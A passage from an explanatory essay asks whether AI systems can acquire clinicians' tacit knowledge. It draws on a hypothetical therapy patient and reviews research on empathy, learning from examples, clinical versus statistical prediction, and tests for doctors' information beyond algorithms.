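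Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply this thinking to language models. They grant that neural networks come much closer to taking part in human societies than earlier AI did, because they learn from what people write. But experts also pass on a great deal in conversation, especially about questions that are still open. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a well-written paper, by a physics professor, that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. The physicists chose not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and partly because it resembled a familiar kind of cranky paper. Much of this judgement came from years of talk within a closed group. Clinicians on a ward probably learn when to worry in a similar way, by talking at handovers and at the bedside, and little of this knowledge is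 published.

### Psychologists on synthesis and stakes

Gavazzi makes a related argument by distinguishing two ways of putting a case together. A language model does abstract synthesis, building a formulation from written descriptions of clients, while a psychologist in a session does concrete synthesis, drawing on the client's words, posture and voice and on what is happening between the two of them. The September 2026 report from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy uses the same contrast and adds that being present to a patient means sustained eye contact in one culture and listening without a constant gaze in another. The two documents aren't independent, since Gavazzi co-wrote the report's introduction.

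The contrast is one of circumstances as well as of kind. A clinical supervisor who hears about Marta from her therapist is also working from a description, and therapists still find supervision useful. The Society's report itself describes a study in which Cioffi and colleagues gave the same written case to ChatGPT and an experienced human supervisor. Trainees rated the feedback without knowing its source. They preferred a version of ChatGPT prompted to act as a Gestalt therapy expert on professional orientation and adaptability, and the human on identifying what the trainee should improve. They rated the two about equally on the relational and emotional side. The study can't settle much, because it used one case and a small group of trainees from a single programme.

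The Society puts more weight on what a therapist has at stake. It argues in its report that empathy, attachment and moral sense evolved and mature over a life of actual relationships, while a model works with approximations distilled from text. Unlike the model, the therapist has a great deal at stake in what happens to the patient. The Society insists that better systems will not remove this difference, because therapy is possible only when the therapist has something at stake.

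Rupture and repair shows how the argument might apply in practice. Marta takes a risk if she admits her anger about the three weeks, because she could hurt the therapist. Software that cannot be hurt may reply just as kindly, but Marta would learn much less from it about how people respond to her anger.

However, caring about a patient can make a therapist's judgment less accurate as well as more accurate. A therapist who cares about Marta will probably pay closer attention to her and remember the fifth month, but her guilt about the leave may also lead her to misread Marta. One psychiatrist whom Weir, Stroud and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* expected a chatbot to avoid this problem altogether, referring to transference and countertransference, the feelings that patients and therapists carry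 over from other relationships and direct at each other.

### Whether empathy requires feeling

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), two philosophers and a bioethicist, argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that AI faces obstacles of principle in medicine and nursing. According to the Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), they claim that simulating empathy with AI is impossible, because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve empathy from a human.

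*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) cites other work on what a patient needs in psychotherapy or long treatment for a chronic illness. The patient must perceive that the clinician attends to her experience, understands it and respects it, and wants to help because her well-being matters in itself. Some writers add that she must sense that the clinician has real and fitting feelings in response to her own. The paper holds that these requirements depend on how the AI is used, and that an AI assistant that only helps with care doesn't have to meet them.

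Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on what "empathy" means. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* distinguishes between recognising what another person feels, sharing the feeling, and being concerned enough to act. It predicts that AI will do quite well at recognition but reports no sign of sharing or concern in current systems. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so a test that requires feeling is stricter than the one the field applies to its own staff. An AI system could plausibly meet the usual definition.

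Some evidence suggests that AI can at least communicate convincingly. *In praise of empathic AI* describes a study of medical questions on an internet forum, in which health professionals judged ChatGPT's bedside manner better than that of verified physicians. But the judges had not asked the questions themselves, and the people who had might have felt differently about the answers once they learned that ChatGPT wrote them. If the benefit of empathy depends on the patient believing that somebody cares, an AI system could provide it only by letting the patient believe something false.

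### What therapists say

Many therapists believe that AI cannot replace them. For *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2026), Blease, Hagström and colleagues surveyed 766 mental health professionals in 30 countries between January and March 2026. They recruited in English and German through professional associations and mailing lists. An optional final question invited brief comments on the topic or the survey, and 354 people gave substantive answers. Two of the researchers read all the comments and sorted them into themes.

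The most prominent theme was that the therapeutic relationship is the core of psychotherapy and that AI cannot simulate or replace it. Some respondents said more specifically that the change therapy brings about happens in bodily and partly unconscious processes. Psychodynamic and psychoanalytic therapists were especially emphatic about this. Respondents were much more welcoming of AI for paperwork and educational material.

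The comments are evidence of what these clinicians believe. The sample consisted of volunteers. The 354 commenters were older than those who left no comment (median age 51 against 44), and 345 of them worked in high-income countries. Just over half the commenters had used AI in their clinical work, so inexperience with the tools doesn't explain the result. Blease and colleagues treat the claim that human presence is irreplaceable as a professional assumption rather than an established fact. They also found that practice differed from the comments. About four in ten of the clinicians surveyed said they used generative AI for treatment planning, which is more central to therapy than paperwork is.

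Weir and colleagues interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors at one American academic health system about hypothetical AI tools and heard more mixed opinions. One family doctor said that knowing patients very well is hard to replace, while others hoped that faster paperwork and diagnosis would leave more time for their relationships with patients.

### The dispute over understanding

The report from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy also relies on the premise that AI models have no internal understanding of their material and lack a robust theory of mind. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to oneself and others. The report cites a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT, to support the claim about understanding. Researchers still disagree about both claims.

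Collins and Thorne come closest to defending the premise with recent evidence. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors, but about a year later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to new human writing about the puzzle or manual corrections by developers, not to better reasoning. They then devised another version, which a panel of models and a panel of people answered very differently, and predicted that the models would soon catch up in the same way. They also describe "overshadowing", in which a model gives a standard answer because it dominates the written record, even when a small change to the question has made that answer absurd.

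Overshadowing would be a danger with Marta's notes, because so much clinical writing treats completed homework and agreement as progress. But the wider argument is hard to test, because if Collins and Thorne can attribute any later success to human writing, no success could count against them. They don't try to define intelligence and ask only how well models can imitate people. On the other side, *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* predicts that AI may match or surpass people at recognising emotional states, which amounts to crediting machines with part of a theory of mind, at least in performance.

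So the two sides are partly talking about different things. Someone who uses "understanding" to mean an inner grasp of what grief is like can deny that a model has it, however accurate the model is. But a therapist deciding whether to trust a model's reading of Marta needs to know how often such readings are correct, including in unusual cases.

### Four claims that are often run together

The case against replication contains four claims, and a clinician can accept some of them and reject others:

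- The information is not in the model's input now.
- Nobody can put it into words.
- Nothing can acquire it without a body or a life among people.
- The act counts only if a person does it.

Gavazzi's statement that language models have no access to the room concerns their input, which technology can change. Blease and colleagues point out that systems that process images and sound can take in more of the bodily side of an exchange. People can also easily supply much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge once somebody realises it's needed. The Society's argument about stakes doesn't depend on the input, because the Society assumes the model already has every word the patient has spoken.

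Experts often can't put their knowledge into words, but that doesn't mean it can't be replicated. Polanyi himself describes experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shock, but they named the wrong syllables when questioned. The right ones were easy to observe once someone had identified them. Polanyi also accepts that motion studies can pick out some of the muscular acts in a skill, though he thinks this analysis is always incomplete because the learner must still find the knack of coordinating them. A system that learns from examples, as trainees do, may not need anyone to put that knack into words.

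In *Expert Intuition in Nursing*, Gobet and Chassy find Benner's five stages too simple to account for research on expert intuition, and propose mechanisms that link a nurse's rapid perception to slower, analytical problem-solving. If intuition has such mechanisms, researchers can study them and perhaps build something similar. An intuition that a clinician can't explain may also be wrong. Uusitalo and colleagues, cited in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, suggest that AI might lack clinicians' touch for detecting a hard-to-define "x-factor" in patients, but add that not all clinicians are good at this.

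The claim about a body and a life among people is the most serious obstacle to replication. Part of Dreyfus's case no longer applies, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence is rule-following, and developers don't write a language model's clinical knowledge into it as rules. His point about regret remains, but its force depends on the task. If a patient who "looks wrong" goes into shock six hours later, the outcome is on record, and a system could learn from thousands of such outcomes without regretting any. Success is much harder to define for the timing of a remark to Marta, who may come back next week because the remark helped or because she is still being agreeable. Helping someone to die with dignity, another of Dreyfus's examples, has no agreed measure of success.

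Dreyfus also accepted that only experts can recognise expertise of this kind. He described people watching videos of paramedics giving resuscitation. Competent viewers mistook competent paramedics for experts, because those paramedics followed the rules the viewers knew. Only expert viewers identified the real experts. If he is right, an outsider has no independent way to check whether a machine lacks the skill, or whether a particular therapist has it. Collins, too, doesn't claim to have proved that machines will never acquire collective knowledge. He writes that people can't make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", and allows that some genius may explain social life tomorrow.

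One argument is that care, by definition, must come from a person. Its defenders can compare care to an apology, which is worth little from someone who did nothing wrong and feels nothing about it. *Why care resists coding* describes care as an embodied practice between people who are both vulnerable, in which somebody must be answerable to the patient. This argument applies mainly to systems that replace a clinician in dealing with patients. The same paper accepts that AI which supports a clinician may be compatible with care if a person remains responsible for interpreting and communicating the result.

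Better sensors and more training data wouldn't answer this objection, but the objection also gives no reason to expect a machine's judgements to be less accurate. Even if a model detected Marta's withdrawal two sessions before her therapist did, Montemayor and colleagues could consistently reply that the therapist should still be the one to talk to her about it. Whether patients recover without a human therapist is a separate question, which trials of AI therapy can address.

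## The case that such skills can be learned or supplied

Trainee therapists learn when to stay silent by sitting through hundreds of sessions and discussing some of them with a supervisor, who has no rule to give them. If people can learn a skill this way, perhaps machines can too. Those who expect AI systems to acquire clinical skills also argue that much of the context a model lacks is missing only because nobody recorded it or passed it on. A therapist needs practice in recognising when patients are hurt, as well as facts about the particular patient. A model might get the practice from training and the facts from a fuller input.

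### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

In a 2014 paper on automation and jobs, the economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the idea that people know more than they can tell. For decades, programmers automated a task by writing down every step, which worked well for payrolls and bank statements. But if the idea is right, many tasks have steps that nobody can write down. In 2003, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had argued that machines could do only the work that programmers could specify completely.

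Suppose a programmer wants to automate a ward nurse's sense that a patient "looks wrong". The nurse mentions grey skin and fast breathing, so he writes a rule that raises an alarm when a patient has both. The alarm goes off for a naturally pale man who has just walked back from the bathroom, and misses a woman whose only change is that she has stopped complaining. He adds exceptions, and exceptions to those, but the nurse still does better.

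Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) explain in *Generative AI at Work* that machine-learning systems get round this problem by inferring their instructions from examples. The programmer would collect recordings of several thousand patients and note which deteriorated within six hours. A program containing millions of adjustable numbers then predicts the outcome for each patient. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved it, and repeats this many times. The resulting numbers capture regularities that nobody wrote down, perhaps including some that the nurse couldn't name. Developers train language models in much the same way, except that the model predicts the next piece of a text.

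A model trained to reproduce what nurses did will pick up their bad habits along with their good judgement. Training it on what happened to the patients instead can reveal which signs matter, even where the nurses are mistaken. Either way, the recordings must contain the signs nurses respond to, or something that usually accompanies them. If a nurse is responding to a smell, video will help only if patients with that smell also tend to look different.

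### Evidence from customer support

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this kind of learning in a workplace. They analysed 3 million chats by 5,172 technical support agents working for a large business software company. Most of the agents were in the Philippines and answered questions from small businesses in the United States. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what the problem was. The best agents asked more questions before offering a solution. They also had skills that are hard to put in a manual, such as calming an angry customer.

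An AI company trained a version of GPT-3, a language model several generations older than today's, on past chats labelled with whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The company gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The resulting tool monitored each conversation and suggested replies visible only to the agent, who could ignore them. It also linked to technical documents.

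The software company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people trained the agents to use it, so members of the same team started in different months. The researchers could therefore compare how an agent's performance changed after getting the tool with how performance changed over the same period among agents who didn't have it. Managers chose who went first, which makes the comparison weaker than a randomised trial, though several other methods of analysis gave similar results.

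Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average, a gain of 0.30 on a starting rate of 1.97. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more. The most skilled fifth did not solve significantly more per hour, and they solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and got slightly lower ratings. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. This is what one would expect if the tool passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else but gave the best agents only advice based on what they already did.

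Two further results support this. After agents got the tool, the similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the topics customers raised might also have changed. During software outages, agents who had used the tool for a few months still finished their chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy. If they hold, the model picked up unstated habits from good agents, and other agents then learned those habits from the model.

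Some of the 15% may be unrelated to tacit skill, since a link to the right document or a ready-made sentence would speed up almost anyone.

This kind of learning is also much easier in a support chat than in a clinic. The customer and the agent type everything they exchange, so the training examples contain nearly the whole interaction. Agents take whichever customer comes next, so there is little shared history for the examples to leave out. The agent usually finds out within the hour whether the solution worked. Marta and her therapist have fourteen months of history, much of what passes between them is unspoken, and a good outcome may take a year to appear and be hard to define. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against generalising from one tool in one firm.

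For therapy, a developer would need recordings of thousands of courses of treatment, with the dates of cancelled sessions and a record of who dropped out. The data might show that patients who become agreeable after an interruption are more likely to drop out. A model trained on it could then flag Marta's three sessions without anyone having written that rule. *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) reports that leading companies in Japan have begun similar pilot projects, using generative AI to capture their workers' tacit knowledge, though systematic models for doing so are still lacking.

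General-purpose models don't yet have all of this skill, even when given a transcript. In *Using LLMs as a clinician support for detecting defense mechanisms* (2026), clinicians and two models, ChatGPT and Gemini, searched therapy transcripts for defence mechanisms, the largely unconscious ways people keep painful thoughts and feelings at a distance. The clinicians agreed well with one another, but the models agreed poorly with the clinicians and with each other. Still, the clinicians' agreement gives some support to the optimists, because it suggests there is a consistent judgement for a model to learn.

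### Ways of supplying the missing context

However well a developer trains a model, it still needs facts about the individual patient. Hospitals can supply some of them by linking the model to their records, so that software copies the relevant parts of the patient's file into the model's input. If the file is too long to fit, the software usually searches it for passages that resemble the question. This search works well for finding a drug allergy, but it is less reliable for finding a childhood memory recorded in an intake assessment, because a question about how treatment is going does not resemble that memory.

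Memory across conversations works similarly. The software saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the input of the next, without changing the model. Rabeyron (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis*, expects that such systems will eventually remember far more of what a patient says than a clinician can. He also asks what the patient would lose, because a therapist who forgets is selecting and condensing. The therapist's note on Marta's fifth month shows that people can select badly, and a complete record would have kept the details.

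Session recordings preserve much that notes leave out. Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, suggest that software could search transcripts for shifts in feeling or phrases with a second meaning, such as "I almost lost it", and alert the therapist. Sound adds tone and pauses, and video adds posture and expression. They think AI therapies cannot yet interpret the finer physical cues but could outdo human therapists at it with advanced sensors. They cite a camera system that infers hidden emotions from changes in blood flow and fleeting facial expressions. A camera might well detect that Marta flushed when the therapist mentioned the break, but a model would need the rest of the context to work out whether she was angry, embarrassed or too warm.

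Wearable sensors can collect data between therapy sessions. Rabeyron mentions devices that track stress, sleep and attention, and software that might predict a manic episode from the way a person types on a phone. The therapist usually lacks this information, so a model with access to it could have context that she doesn't.

All these methods require someone to decide in advance what to collect. A model that asks questions can instead consider which explanations fit its input and ask for the information that would distinguish them. For the man with worsening asthma in Weiner's study, asking whether he could afford his inhaler would have been enough. But even when something in the input prompts the question, the person answering has to know the answer and be willing to give it.

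Applied to Marta, the methods might work as follows.

| Method | What it could add | What it would still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Linked records | The winter her mother spent in hospital | What the note on the fifth month omitted |
| Memory of earlier conversations | The therapist's worries in the fifth month, if she typed them at the time | Anything she never typed |
| Session recordings | How often Marta used to argue, and that she has stopped | What happened outside the sessions |
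| Video | The coat and the quick "fine" | Why she kept the coat on |
| Wearable sensor | Any change in her sleep since the therapist's leave | What keeps her awake |
| Questions to the therapist | The three-week absence and the reason for it | That Marta has told her sister she may stop |

The knowledge these methods could add is mostly what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't. If several of the methods were combined, a model would have more information about Marta than most colleagues her therapist might consult.

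### A supervisor and ChatGPT on the same case

Cioffi and colleagues blindly compared ChatGPT with a human supervisor in *Can AI Technologies Support Clinical Supervision?* (2025). Both worked from a detailed document containing the patient's history, a psychological assessment, a description of the patient's personality, and the therapist's account of the first three sessions, including what the therapist had felt during them. The supervisor wrote one piece of feedback and ChatGPT-4 wrote two, one with no preparation and one after a long prompt about Gestalt supervision that the researchers had developed in an earlier study.

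The trainees' questionnaire had 16 items in four areas. The prompted version beat the supervisor in only one area, professional orientation and adaptability, which covered ethics and how well the feedback suited the trainee's level. The prompted version and the supervisor both did better than the unprompted version on the relational and emotional side, so telling the model what kind of supervision the trainees wanted made a noticeable difference.

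The trainees completed only 25, 24 and 22 questionnaires for the three pieces of feedback, all on one case and with one supervisor. They rated their satisfaction, and nobody checked whether the advice was right or helped the patient. If Dreyfus is correct that only experts can recognise expertise, trainees may be poor judges of it. The supervisor also lacked some of his usual advantages in this design, because he couldn't ask the therapist a question or hear her hesitate. Still, the therapist's written account included her own feelings during the sessions, which people often assume is information a model can't have.

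### Simulated mentalizing

Mentalizing means understanding what people do in terms of their thoughts, feelings, beliefs and intentions. Fonagy helped develop a psychotherapy based on it. He and Yirmiya argue that a language model can simulate part of this ability. The model infers a person's state of mind from the text and earlier exchanges, then fits its reply to that state, without having feelings of its own.

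As evidence, Yirmiya and Fonagy cite theory-of-mind tasks on which AI has equalled or surpassed people. They also describe an experiment in which ChatGPT responded to emotional scenarios as someone with borderline personality disorder might, and its answers closely matched clinical ratings of emotional awareness. They acknowledge that models have more trouble with subtle states of mind, especially when the emotions are negative. The experiment was easier than clinical work in one respect, because the researchers told ChatGPT the diagnosis, whereas Marta's therapist has to work out what is going on.

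In their theory, therapy works mainly by building epistemic trust, a willingness to learn from another person. A patient who feels the therapist has understood her story becomes more open to seeing herself and others differently. She tries out the new understanding with people outside therapy, and the change is more likely to last if they respond well. A simulation might get as far as making her feel understood.

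Yirmiya and Fonagy doubt that it would get much further. They think this kind of trust depends on the other party being a person who means well. A patient talking to an AI system also gets no practice in working out how another mind sees her, and the two never reach what Yirmiya and Fonagy call "We-mode", a state of shared understanding and intention. They add that software that keeps adapting to the patient may never produce a real rupture. If it misreads her, that is a technical error rather than one person failing to understand another, so there is no relationship to repair. But they leave open whether a patient might practice mentalizing by imagining a mind behind the replies.

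These limits matter most if software replaces the therapist. A system that only advises Marta's therapist needs a good estimate of what Marta is feeling, but it can leave the trust and the repair to the therapist. Yirmiya and Fonagy favour this supporting role and suggest that AI could improve therapists' mentalizing, for example by letting trainees practise on simulated patients.

### Objections and replies

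One objection to learning from examples is that they record what a therapist said and how the patient fared, but seldom why she kept silent. Suppose that in 100 recorded sessions, patients say much the same thing and then pause. The therapist speaks in 60 sessions and waits in the other 40 because those patients once told her they hate being interrupted. If the recordings leave out that earlier remark, a model learns only that therapists usually speak, and it will recommend interrupting those 40 patients too.

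The reply is that the model doesn't need to be told why the therapist waited if the recordings contain whatever prompted the wait. If the recordings include earlier sessions, the model could learn that therapists wait for patients who have complained about being interrupted, even if no therapist ever said so. But if the therapist waited because of something the recordings don't capture, more recordings of the same kind won't help.

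Training a model on outcomes can also lead to bad recommendations. Therapists may stay silent more often with patients who tolerate silence, and those patients may do better anyway. A model trained on the results could associate silence with improvement and recommend it for a patient it would frighten. Researchers could randomise small choices, such as whether a reminder goes out the evening before a session or the same morning, to test their effects. Randomising whether a therapist raises a rupture in the therapeutic relationship would be much harder to justify.

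Rabeyron points out that current AI systems usually reply as soon as they have an answer, so the alternation of speech and silence that psychoanalysts rely on can't develop. A developer could easily add a delay, but the system would still have to learn when to wait and for how long.

Another objection is that recording may change what patients disclose. Some of the family doctors Huang and colleagues interviewed reported this, though their impressions can't show how much patients held back. If the most guarded patients refuse to be recorded, a model trained on the remaining sessions will also have few examples of people like them. Rabeyron suggests that strong encryption could eventually assure patients of complete confidentiality, which no one can be sure of with a human clinician. That might reassure a patient who fears hackers, but it wouldn't help Marta if she worries that her therapist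 will play the session back and hear how angry she sounded.

Consent also limits what clinics may collect. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy says patients are entitled to know how these tools are used in their care and to have a genuine opportunity to decline. It considers removing identifying details a minimum, and warns that the details that make a case specific enough to analyse are often the ones that identify the people in it. In Marta's case, these would include her mother's winter in hospital and the funeral. Removing them would protect her privacy but also take away the context the model needed.

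A clinic can avoid part of this conflict by keeping the data on its own systems and using it only for Marta's care. She might agree to that and still refuse to let a company train its next model on her sessions. Such refusals would make it harder to collect the thousands of recorded therapies a model could learn the skill from. Marta also can't consent for the other people she talks about in the recordings, including her mother and sister, who haven't been asked.

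## Whether what clinicians alone know improves their decisions

Some people think a therapist's skill is beyond any machine, and others want to teach it to one. Both groups assume that what Marta's therapist knows, and the model doesn't, would lead the therapist to a better decision. Sceptics questioned this long before language models existed. They accept that clinicians have private information, but doubt that clinicians use it well.

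### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In clinical prediction, a psychologist or doctor weighs the facts mentally. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule, such as a points score with weights taken from earlier cases, combines them. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tested both on the same question, such as how students would do at college or whether prisoners would break parole. In nearly all of them the rule did at least as well as the clinician. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine et al., 2024) quotes his later remark that no other controversy in social science had produced so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction".

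Meehl accepted that clinicians should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. That person should disregard the prediction, because the formula leaves out broken legs, which are rare.

It is hard to recognise which facts, like a broken leg, justify overruling a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their changes do more harm than good. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious, but Marta's therapist remembers a single episode from the fifth month and has to interpret what it means for the present.

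*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covers 136 studies of predictions about people's health or behaviour. Formulas clearly did better in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, while the two were about equal in 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The pattern also held for more experienced clinicians. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though one would expect them to pick up private information there. Grove and Meehl, discussing the same studies in 1996, attributed the eight exceptions to chance and to clinicians having had more information than the formula, which leaves open the possibility that private information sometimes helps.

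An experiment with students suggests how an interview can make predictions worse. For *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson asked students to predict two fellow students' grades for a semester. The predictors had useful background on both, including earlier grades, and interviewed one of them, asking whatever they liked. In some interviews, the interviewee secretly used a random system to choose the answers. The interviewers formed impressions just as confidently from random answers as from real ones, and their predictions were worse with an interview than without one. Dana and colleagues argue that this happens because people can make sense of almost anything someone tells them, and because irrelevant details lead them to give good evidence less weight. In another of their experiments, participants preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

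Marta's therapist could make the same mistake if she let the coat and the quick "fine" outweigh the improvement in Marta's questionnaire score.

The interview experiments involved students, short conversations and an outcome that earlier grades predict well. Marta's therapist has known her for much longer, and has no comparable formula for telling whether she is withdrawing. Much of the older evidence also concerns how people combine facts rather than how they notice them. If a nurse rates how ill a patient looks from one to five, that rating can go into a formula alongside his pulse.

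The success of formulas does not automatically extend to language models. Meehl's formulas combined a fixed list of facts, and researchers had compared their predictions with actual outcomes. A general-purpose model that reads Marta's notes and recommends fortnightly sessions has not been checked this way on patients like her.

### A test for what the data leave out

Comparing accuracy can't reveal whether a clinician has useful private information. She might have it and still lose to the formula because she handles the recorded facts badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that separates the two. It needs three things for each patient: the recorded data X, the doctor's decision Ŷ and the eventual outcome Y. The test works as follows:

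1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the doctors' two decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count how many decisions in the resulting dataset are wrong.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, making a new dataset each time.
5. Work out how often a shuffled dataset contains fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random.

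Suppose two men have the same test results. The doctor admits one, who needs an urgent procedure that night, and sends the other home, where he recovers. Swapping these decisions would make both wrong. If doctors used only the recorded data, swapping decisions between patients with the same data would help about as often as it hurt, and the real decisions would do about as well as sets shuffled this way. If hardly any shuffled set does as well as the real one, the doctors must be using other information that bears on the outcome. In statistical terms, the test checks whether the outcome Y and the doctor's decision Ŷ are independent given the recorded data X.

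Including more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the later pairs are less alike. Unless a pair matches exactly, a doctor may be responding to a small difference in the recorded data.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding from the gut who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors must decide whether to admit such patients or send them home. They can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin, fainting and liver disease. Guidelines classify patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home.

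The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. They defined a bad outcome as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
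|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Rule: score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Rule: score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Rule: score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than all three rules, but the swaps showed that they had information the score did not include. Of 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on the nine facts, 956 had received the same decision or had the same outcome, so swapping their decisions did not change the number of errors. In the other 44 pairs, the doctors had made the better choice in 42 and the worse one in 2. If they had no information beyond the nine facts, about 22 of each would be expected. Even with 500 pairs, where the split was 21 to 2, almost none of the 1,000 shuffled datasets had as few errors as the real decisions. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1, which could plausibly be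 chance.

This is strong evidence that the doctors used other information, but weaker evidence that the information mattered much, since it made a visible difference in about 4% of pairs. However, the doctors admitted most patients, so they had few chances to show that they could tell two matching patients apart.

The test also doesn't identify the extra information doctors used. Alur and colleagues suggest it could be whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, and the record may not list them, but a doctor can ask. A doctor could also have used something in the chart that isn't one of the score's nine facts, such as the patient's age, which a language model with the full record would have too. The result therefore shows only that doctors used information missing from the score, not that any of it was tacit.

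A decision can also affect the outcome used to judge it. An admitted patient may have an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome and makes the admission look right, whereas a patient sent home can have one only if he comes back. Alur and colleagues argue that this is much less of a problem here because a different specialist decided on procedures and the data included later readmissions. The effect may still have favoured the doctors somewhat.

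### How a less accurate doctor can add information

The doctors' accuracy was low partly because they were cautious. In the table, an unnecessary night in hospital and a missed haemorrhage each count as one error, but emergency doctors don't treat them as equally serious. The most accurate rule, admitting only patients with scores above 7, would have sent home 27% of those who later had a bad outcome.

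A doctor can also be worse than an algorithm at using the recorded facts but know something that isn't recorded. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded part, X, an unrecorded part, U, and random noise. The algorithm is given the exact value of X and no information about U. The doctor observes both, but only as good or bad.

With invented numbers and no noise, suppose two patients both have a recorded risk of 8. The unrecorded part is +1 for the first, perhaps because he takes a blood thinner, and −1 for the second, so their true risks are 9 and 7. The algorithm predicts 8 for both and is off by 1 each time. The doctor counts each bad sign as +1 and each good sign as −1, so she gives the first patient 2 and the second 0. She is off by 7 each time, but she ranks the patients correctly, which the algorithm can't do. Someone with both sets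 of predictions could start from the algorithm's 8, notice that the doctor is more worried about the first patient, and arrive at 9 and 7.

So a hospital that replaced the doctor because the algorithm was more accurate would lose information that could have improved the algorithm's predictions. Predictions would also get worse if the doctor used her own instead of the algorithm's.

### Finding the patients for whom judgement helps

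Knowing that doctors add something on average doesn't help a hospital decide when to listen to them. Exact matching soon leaves too few patients to compare. In a 2024 study, Alur and colleagues divided 2,893 of the same bleeding patients by the nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

Their alternative is to group patients who differ on paper but whom no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. Formally, a group S qualifies if |Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every algorithm f of that type, which means that within the group, no such algorithm's predictions vary with the outcome by more than a small amount, α. The hospital then checks whether the doctors' judgements vary with the outcome in that group, and uses them only if they do.

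If the covariance between the doctor's judgement and the outcome within a group is c, the method guarantees that a simple formula using that judgement will have a mean squared error at least 4c² − 2α lower than that of any algorithm of the chosen type. A covariance of 0.1 would reduce the error by at least 0.04 − 2α. The guarantee assumes that the groups meet the condition, which is hard to confirm with limited data.

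The researchers divided the bleeding patients into seven groups using decision trees with at most three successive questions. The doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes among patients the trees couldn't separate. But using those decisions for everyone reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 patients the researchers had set aside, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives the sceptics some support, because information that a test can detect may improve predictions only slightly when averaged over all patients.

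What doctors alone know may be more useful if a hospital consults them selectively. Under one policy, doctors would decide in only one of the seven groups, and a fixed rule would decide for the other 86% of patients. The hospital would have admitted 97.4% of the patients who had bad outcomes, and its rate of unnecessary admissions would have been 54%, compared with the doctors' 77%. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use, because under guidelines an automated rule should catch at least 99% of patients who have bad outcomes. They also chose it from 2,187 possible policies using the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

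In a companion paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) applied the method to chest X-rays. They compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting complete or partial lung collapse on 500 images. Overall, neither group was reliably better. But on 148 of the images, almost 30%, every algorithm reported a collapse, and the radiologists correctly ruled out between 19% and 48% of the false alarms. They also missed between 7% and 27% of the real cases, but on balance all three still did better than the algorithms on these images.

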